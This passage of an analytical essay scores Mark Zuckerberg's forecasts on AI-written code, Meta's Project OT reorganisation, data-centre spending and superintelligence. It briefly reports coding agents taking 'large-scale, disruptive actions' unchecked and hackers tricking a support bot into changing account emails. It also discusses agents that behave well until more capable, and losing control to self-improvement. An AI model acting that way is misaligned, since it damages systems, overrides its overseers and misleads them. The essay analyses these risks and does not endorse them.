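- Another target was for 80 per cent of mid-level and senior engineers to adopt AI tools. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* notes that this one had nothing to do with the share of code.

If all engineers write the same amount of code, the first target guarantees only that about 49 per cent of the total is written using AI, because it asks 65 per cent of engineers to use AI for 75 per cent of their code. "AI-assisted" is an even weaker standard, because it can include the autocomplete that Zuckerberg told Patel he didn't mean. The Scalable Machine Learning goal is closest to his forecast, since that organisation works on models. But a senior engineering manager there wrote, "We are not tracking this via metrics," so people outside Meta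 can't tell whether the organisation reached the goal, and people inside may not be able to either.

Anthropic has disclosed much more. It reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure, and a company about to sell shares has reason to present itself as far ahead. Even so, the gap between the two figures shows that whether a forecast looks accurate depends heavily on what is counted.

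If Zuckerberg had made his three forecasts about Anthropic, with a deadline of September 2026, he would have been right that the company would have an AI as good as a mid-level engineer, and right by a wide margin that AI would write most of the code. He would probably have been wrong that AI would do half of the development, because people still led most of the work of deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing the data. AI's share might be higher if it were measured by the work AI did rather than the work it led.

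This is why the LlamaCon forecast is too vague to score. If "development" meant writing code, the forecast may well have come true at Meta by April 2026 or soon after. If it meant the whole job of building a model, the forecast almost certainly didn't come true, since Anthropic had barely started on that two months earlier. Zuckerberg was asked about code but answered with the broader word "development", and nothing else he said on stage shows which he meant.

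### Project OT

The best evidence about Meta comes from figures it gave only to its employees. Katie Paul of Reuters obtained them for *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (26 August 2026). According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, she used scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and spoke to more than 20 people with knowledge of the company.

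Zuckerberg and his senior managers drew up the plan at his Hawaii compound in January 2026 and called it Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. AI agents would do much of the daily work, and small groups of staff would supervise them. Product teams of 10 to 20 specialists would become "pods" of three to five people, all titled "builder", and the plan would remove most middle managers. By June at least 11 units had adopted pods.

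In some scenarios, executives explored cutting many teams by up to 60 per cent through layoffs and transfers. One human-resources executive projected layoffs at least as large as those of three years earlier, which had removed about a quarter of the staff. Meta planned two rounds, in May and November. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and a source told NPR that another 7,000 were moving to AI teams (Michigan Public, *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI*, 2026).

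Meta confirmed that the project existed but said that the 60 per cent applied only to scenarios for certain teams, that several major units were excluded, and that it had never intended to cut the whole company by that much. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta also said that the scenarios always included moving people to other jobs. Gergely Orosz, a former engineer who writes about the industry, guesses that Meta was planning to lay off 30 to 40 per cent of all staff (Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*). Reuters couldn't establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. By then employees were in open revolt and the data on agents was disappointing, so either could have been the reason.

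Four of the internal figures became famous. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, set them out as changes on the year before:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | Up 220 per cent |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | Up 36 per cent |
| Major technical and security incidents | Up 40 per cent |
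| Staff time spent fixing those incidents | Up 70 per cent |

Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, gave the first two in an internal post in June. Meta declined to comment on the internal data.

The usual interpretation, that agents produced a flood of code and little of value, is too harsh. Much work on platforms and infrastructure is never meant to reach users as a feature, so the 220 and the 36 don't measure two ends of the same process. And 36 per cent more features would be an excellent year for most software companies. Meta had about as many employees at the end of June as a year earlier, even counting the people who were about to leave, so the gain didn't come from hiring. It might not have come from AI either, since managers who want more releases can get them by approving smaller ones. Bosworth's figures can't separate these causes because they have no comparison group,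 such as similar teams that worked without agents.

The incident figures are also ambiguous. If code changes more than tripled and incidents rose by 40 per cent, then incidents per change fell by more than half, while incidents per feature hardly changed. Agents may have made many trivial changes that couldn't have broken anything, in which case the fall in incidents per change makes their code look more reliable than it was. The time spent on each incident rose by about a fifth, which could be because engineers were repairing code that none of them had written, or because the people who knew the code had left.

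Orosz gives good reasons to take the second explanation seriously. He reports that, besides the layoffs, infrastructure and product teams lost 20 to 30 per cent of their engineers to data labelling and other AI training work, and that some of them were the only people who understood important systems. But the upheaval can't explain everything, because infrastructure teams had raised reliability warnings in March, two months before the layoffs. An internal post in April also complained that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Agents probably caused some of the damage and the reorganisation made it worse.

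In June, hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House, by asking Meta's new AI support bot to change the accounts' email addresses. This was the most embarrassing incident, but it is weak evidence about AI-written code because the bot was badly designed and would have been just as dangerous if people had written every line of it.

The first of the four figures allows a rough estimate of AI's share of the code, which none of them measures directly. For every 100 changes to platforms and infrastructure a year earlier, there were now 320. If employees were still writing 100 by hand, AI must have written most of the other 220, which make up 69 per cent of the total. The true share could be higher, because people who have agents tend to write less by hand. It could also be lower if agents split their work into smaller changes, since the count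 ignores size.

That was in June, four months before the Patel window closed, and coding agents improved a good deal in those months. The group that builds Meta's models may have lagged behind the rest of the company. Mann reported that Meta strictly limited how its applied AI engineering division could use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because it feared that their output would end up in its own training data. One memo told teams to pause some tasks. Even with those limits, it would be surprising if AI wasn't writing more than half of the code for Muse by October 2026, when the figure at Anthropic was over 90 per cent. The forecast was probably met. A strict grader who also required the code to be better than a very good engineer's would call it partly met, because Meta has released nothing that shows this.

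The exaggerated version, that AI would write "most of Meta's code," may also have come close to true if AI was writing most of the changes to platforms and infrastructure, which are a large part of Meta's engineering.

### The July admission

At a staff meeting at the start of July 2026, Zuckerberg said that the development of agents over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He predicted that the benefits would come within three to six months. He also conceded that Meta's bets on agents "haven't come to fruition yet", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*.

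Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI lab, responded that Zuckerberg had been talking about the whole industry. An industry-wide disappointment is hard to reconcile with METR's finding in November that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. The remark makes more sense as a description of Meta, which had planned a reorganisation in January around agents that weren't ready for it in May. Meta gave investors a more favourable account on its earnings call later in July. Executives have a reason to sound upbeat on those calls, and Zuckerberg had a reason to sound modest in front of staff who were afraid for their jobs.

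The admission doesn't count against the forecast he gave Patel, because AI can write most of a company's code without making the company much more productive. Zuckerberg had said in the same interview that it wasn't as if AI could write code "and now all of a sudden everything is just improving massively". Some years earlier, he said, Meta's advertising team had tried to automate its experiments on how to rank ads, and found that it already had more good ideas than it could test. It was short of computing power and, even with more than three billion users, short of people to run the tests on. Faster coding wouldn't have helped with either shortage.

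He was right, and his view explains what happened at Meta in 2026 better than anything in the reported plans for Project OT. The plan assumed that teams less than half the size could do the same work once agents wrote the code. Orosz points out that a pod of five can't cover holidays and illness, and he reckons that a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers.

Zuckerberg's July forecast runs until the beginning of January 2027. Meta launched much stronger models in October, but "benefits" could mean anything from more features to lower costs, so the forecast will be too vague to score unless Meta says which it meant.

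## Forecasts about data centres and personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg responded to Meta's shortage of computing power by buying far more of it. Since January 2024 he has announced in advance how many chips and how much power and money this would take. These forecasts are easier to check than his others, but they show the least foresight when they come true because they are about Meta's own plans.

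### Chips, power and money

| Forecast | Made | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024 | January 2024 | Meta bought about 374,000, by an outside estimate | Probably met |
| $60 to 65 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 | January 2025 | $72.2 billion | Partly met |
| About a gigawatt of new computing and more than 1.3 million chips in 2025 | January 2025 | No figures from Meta | Unknown |
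| Prometheus data centre online in 2026 | July 2025 | First phase apparently running | Partly met so far |
| Hyperion data centre able to grow to five gigawatts "over several years" | July 2025 | Still growing | Not due |
| At least $600 billion of US spending through 2028 | September 2025 | About $212 billion of capital expenditure worldwide in 2025 and 2026 | Not due |

The H100 was the leading chip for training AI models when Zuckerberg made the first of these forecasts. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Meta bought about 150,000 H100s in 2023 and 224,000 chips of the same generation in 2024. Some may not have been installed by the end of December 2024, but the total of about 374,000 is close enough to his forecast to count it as correct.

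He gave the 2025 numbers in the Facebook post where he also promised a leading Llama 4. According to Meta (2026), its capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly servers and data centres) was $72.2 billion that year. This was 11 per cent above the top of his range, so he underestimated the spending if he meant the range as an estimate, but kept his promise if he meant that Meta would spend at least $60 billion.

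Zuckerberg's forecasts of Meta's spending are a weak test of his foresight, whether or not they came true, because they are mostly plans, like his 2018 promise to hire more content reviewers. Investors can learn from them what he intends, but not whether he is right about AI. His forecasts in gigawatts and chips were a better test, since Meta can't decide how quickly a utility connects a site or Nvidia fills an order. However, Meta doesn't appear to have published how many gigawatts or chips it had at the end of 2025.

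Meta didn't predict its own spending very well. In July 2025 its finance chief, Susan Li, said she expected "similarly significant" growth in dollars in 2026 (Fortune, 2025). Spending rose by $33 billion in 2025, so similar growth would have taken it to about $105 billion. Meta's first forecast for 2026 was already higher, at $115 to 135 billion, and it has raised the bottom of the range at every quarterly report since, according to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the October range as $135 to 145 billion. Meta spent about $86 billion in the first nine months, so to reach even the bottom of that range it would have to spend about $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 40 per cent more than in the third.

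The build-out now uses all the cash that the business produces. Free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, fell from $52.1 billion in 2024 to $43.6 billion in 2025. Meta (2026) reported $784 million for the second quarter of 2026, compared with $8.5 billion a year earlier, and free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter. Long-term debt nearly tripled in 18 months, to $83.7 billion in June. Meta can probably sustain this spending for a while, since its revenue was still growing by 26 per cent and it held about $90 billion in cash and securities in June.

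Zuckerberg named the two largest sites in July 2025. He told investors that Prometheus, in Ohio, would probably be the world's first cluster of more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) presented the site's first phase as part of the infrastructure behind the Muse models, which suggests that some of Prometheus is running, though not necessarily a full gigawatt. It may not have been the first cluster to reach that size. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that his Colossus 2 cluster had reached a gigawatt, although outside analysts doubted that it had enough cooling.

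*Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Meta had raised its baseline budget for Hyperion, its Louisiana site, from $10 billion to $50 billion. The increase took less than two years, according to *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg had described a site of two gigawatts or more in January 2025, so much of the increase probably pays for a larger project rather than higher costs for the original one.

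Zuckerberg gave the $600 billion forecast when President Trump asked him at a White House dinner in September 2025 how much Meta would invest. He was then heard on a microphone telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted. He later explained that he had briefed Trump on two figures, one through 2028 and a higher one through the end of the decade, and had chosen the lower. The total is easier to reach because, according to Li, it covers everything Meta invests in its American operations, including hiring.

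The $600 billion figure looks plausible even without hiring. Counting from the start of 2025, Meta would need to spend about $388 billion more in 2027 and 2028 to reach it, or $194 billion a year. Gerut quotes a forecast from S&P Global that capital expenditure across the technology industry will rise by about half in 2027. If Meta's rose as fast and then stayed level, its total spending would pass $600 billion in 2028. Some of that money will go abroad, however, so the margin is thin.

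### If superintelligence comes late

A company could waste a great deal of money on data centres if AI progress stalled. Zuckerberg has never denied this, and in 2025 he said in Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg* that a bubble or a slower build-out wouldn't be "the end of the world, although it will be expensive".

On the October 2025 earnings call, Zuckerberg said that people's estimates of when superintelligence would arrive ranged from a few years to seven or more. He argued that building early would put Meta in the best position if it arrived soon. If it took longer, Meta would use the extra computing to improve its advertising and recommendations. At worst, he said, Meta would slow construction for a while until it needed the capacity it had already built.

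This is a sensible argument for land, buildings and power connections, which keep their value for decades. It is weaker for chips, which usually cost more than the buildings around them, lose much of their advantage within about five years, and may be obsolete by the time the company has a use for them. The advertising business gives Meta a fallback that a pure AI company lacks, but the fallback is untested because progress hasn't been slow. Meta took the risk with little to go on. In October 2026 Zuckerberg told the podcast Cheeky Pint that at the end of 2025 the company had decided to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before it had seen the new models.

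### The July 2025 memo

On 30 July 2025, the day Meta reported its second-quarter results, Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a short memo about what Meta's computing power was for. He promised everyone a superintelligence that they could direct towards their own goals. He wrote that rivals, whom he did not name, wanted instead to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole.

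Zuckerberg opened the memo by writing that over the previous few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". Good evidence for this would be a change to a model or its training that an AI found by itself, and a measurement of how much the change improved the next model. Google had published similar evidence in May 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system, which ran on Gemini, sped up a calculation used in training Gemini and cut the total training time by 1 per cent.

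Meta offered less evidence. When an analyst on the earnings call asked about self-improvement, Zuckerberg described teams that were starting to use Llama 4 to build agents that would improve Facebook's recommendation algorithm. Investment Wiki's *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2025 Q2* summarises his answer as a small step on an optimistic trajectory. A language model that improves a recommendation algorithm isn't improving itself, because the better algorithm doesn't make the language model any better. "Undeniable" was therefore much too strong for the evidence Meta gave. But "slow for now" implied that self-improvement would speed up, and Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude leads suggest he was right about the industry as a whole.

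In his next sentence, Zuckerberg said that superintelligence was "now in sight". This is too vague to score because he didn't name tasks on which AI would surpass the best people or give a year. The evidence as of December 2026 is very uneven. An AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians considered the hardest open problem in their field, but in January the best model tested on simple visual puzzles did worse than six-year-olds. Someone who thought in July 2025 that superintelligence was decades away should be less confident now.

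He also wrote that the rest of the decade "seems likely to be the decisive period" for whether superintelligence would empower people or replace large parts of society. This is also too vague to score, because he could call the decade decisive whatever people find in 2030 about who controls the best models, what they cost and whether employers mostly use them to assist workers or to replace them. Meta's own example isn't encouraging, because six months after the memo its managers were planning to replace much of the staff with agents.

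In the most concrete of these forecasts, Zuckerberg wrote that devices like glasses, which see and hear what the wearer does, "will become our primary computing devices". This would come true if most people did more of their computing through glasses than through phones or laptops. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, over three times as many as the year before, while phone makers ship more than 1.2 billion smartphones a year. Reality Labs, the Meta division responsible for glasses and virtual reality headsets, had revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025, hardly more than in 2024, and lost $19.2 billion. Weak headset sales may be hiding growth in revenue from glasses. The forecast is still far from true, but it can't be counted as a miss because Zuckerberg gave no date. By August 2026 he was describing glasses as one of several devices through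 which people would reach their agents.

The memo is easy to criticise because it doesn't define superintelligence, give a date or offer evidence. The benefits it describes are also oddly small for a superintelligence, which would help people to be better friends, have adventures and spend less time in productivity software. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) contrasted the drive for superintelligence with AI's existing benefits to Meta, which were better advertising and a 5 per cent increase in time spent on Facebook.

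The pitch was modest, but the technology could still be coming, and a company that sells to consumers will naturally describe what they might do with it. The missing date matters more, because Zuckerberg was asking investors to accept enormous spending on the strength of the claim. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, accuses him of habitually presenting a possible future as imminent and changing his targets when people don't adopt it. Daly has a point about the imminence, but Zuckerberg had set no targets here that he could change.

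### Why he didn't expect a sudden takeoff

Three months before the memo, Patel presented Zuckerberg with the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that once AI can do software engineering and AI research, a company could run millions of copies of it and repeat the progress from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling" and gave it as a reason for Meta's work on coding agents, but he doubted it would happen that fast.

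His reason was that a company has to build physical things. Before it can run a gigawatt cluster, Nvidia has to make its new systems stable, and then somebody has to design the network, get the permits, put up the building and find the energy. If the energy comes from gas turbines, those have their own supply chain. More intelligence helps with some of these steps, but then the slowest remaining step sets the pace. People also need time to learn how to use an assistant. His advertising team had found that it could think of good experiments faster than it could run them.

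Progress since then fits this fairly well. It has been much faster than almost everyone expected, but no lab has made two years' worth of progress in a few weeks. That is weak evidence, though, because an intelligence explosion is supposed to begin when AI can do AI research by itself, and people still lead most of that research.

A more serious problem is that several of the bottlenecks, such as permits, limit hardware but not algorithms. Zuckerberg made the same point in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that a self-improving system could in theory get at least 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. One gigawatt would then be as useful as twenty Hyperions would have been before. This doesn't quite contradict what he told Patel, because finding those improvements requires experiments, which need chips. But if he thinks a hundredfold gain is a real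 possibility, permits and turbines are no longer a good reason to expect a gradual takeoff. The best part of his argument is now the shortage of testing capacity.

### The August 2026 essay

*The Future is for Everyone* is about ten times as long as the memo and contains the nearest thing to a date that Zuckerberg has given. He wrote that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". If "few" means three to five, the deadline is between August 2029 and August 2031. He also predicted that AI would lead to more employment "over time", but gave no deadline.

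Most of the essay is about safety. Zuckerberg argued that because people want incompatible things, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others, however good its makers' intentions. He concluded that the safest course is to give everyone a superintelligence and let them check one another. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases without deserving to, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

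He recognised that self-improvement could upset this balance. A system running on a small share of the world's computing might become so efficient that it outmatched everyone else combined. He proposed that Meta and other companies build enough capacity to devote what they needed to self-improvement to stay competitive, and still use the "significant majority" to serve people. Barmann (2026) reported in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* that he repeated the idea in a post on 15 September, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

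On Zuckerberg's own numbers, using most computing to serve people wouldn't be enough to keep that share ahead. If a fifth of all computing goes to self-improvement and the systems there become 100 times as efficient, they would have 25 times the effective computing power of the four-fifths that serve people. The larger share keeps its advantage only if it receives each improvement almost as soon as the systems find it, and Zuckerberg didn't explain what would guarantee that.

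He was also too quick to conclude that if billions of people used AI agents, the labs would have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to act on people's wishes. He argued that people won't adopt agents they can't trust. But people can only judge how an agent has behaved so far, and it could be helpful for years and then behave differently once it was more capable or had more to gain.

The published criticism came from several directions:

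- Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, asked how Meta expected to control something far smarter than people when AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quoted him.
- Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had turned safety into a question of who holds power, when the labs might lose control of the systems altogether.
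- Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, argued that superintelligence can't be for everyone if Meta and a few similar companies own the computing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly have more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

Goodman's objection is hard for Zuckerberg to answer, because Zuckerberg's remedy for concentrated power is for companies like Meta to build more data centres. He did promise that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and that he wouldn't be the sole decision-maker. This is a real concession, but a limited one because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

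### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI lab, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Wang wrote that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

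The proof supports the part of his post about intelligence. It is much weaker evidence of how fast the rest of the world will change, because Zuckerberg's bottlenecks matter least in mathematics. Claude didn't need a laboratory, a building permit or a million users to test an idea on. Wang seems to agree. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", which is close to what Zuckerberg told Patel.

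The post alarmed commentators who rarely agree. Jon Favreau, formerly Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, called it madness, and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings it would take. Wang replied that he had meant the path was "not inevitable". He cited Meta's decision to delay the Muse agent for several months and Zuckerberg's call to use most computing power to serve customers as examples of restraint.

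But Zuckerberg's plan doesn't fully address Wang's warning. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes Wang as finding it equally hard to imagine people staying in control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Giving everyone such a system wouldn't obviously help, since each owner would have the same problem. Wang also thought there was less time. Zuckerberg had written in 2025 that the rest of the decade would be decisive, while Wang emphasised the next year.
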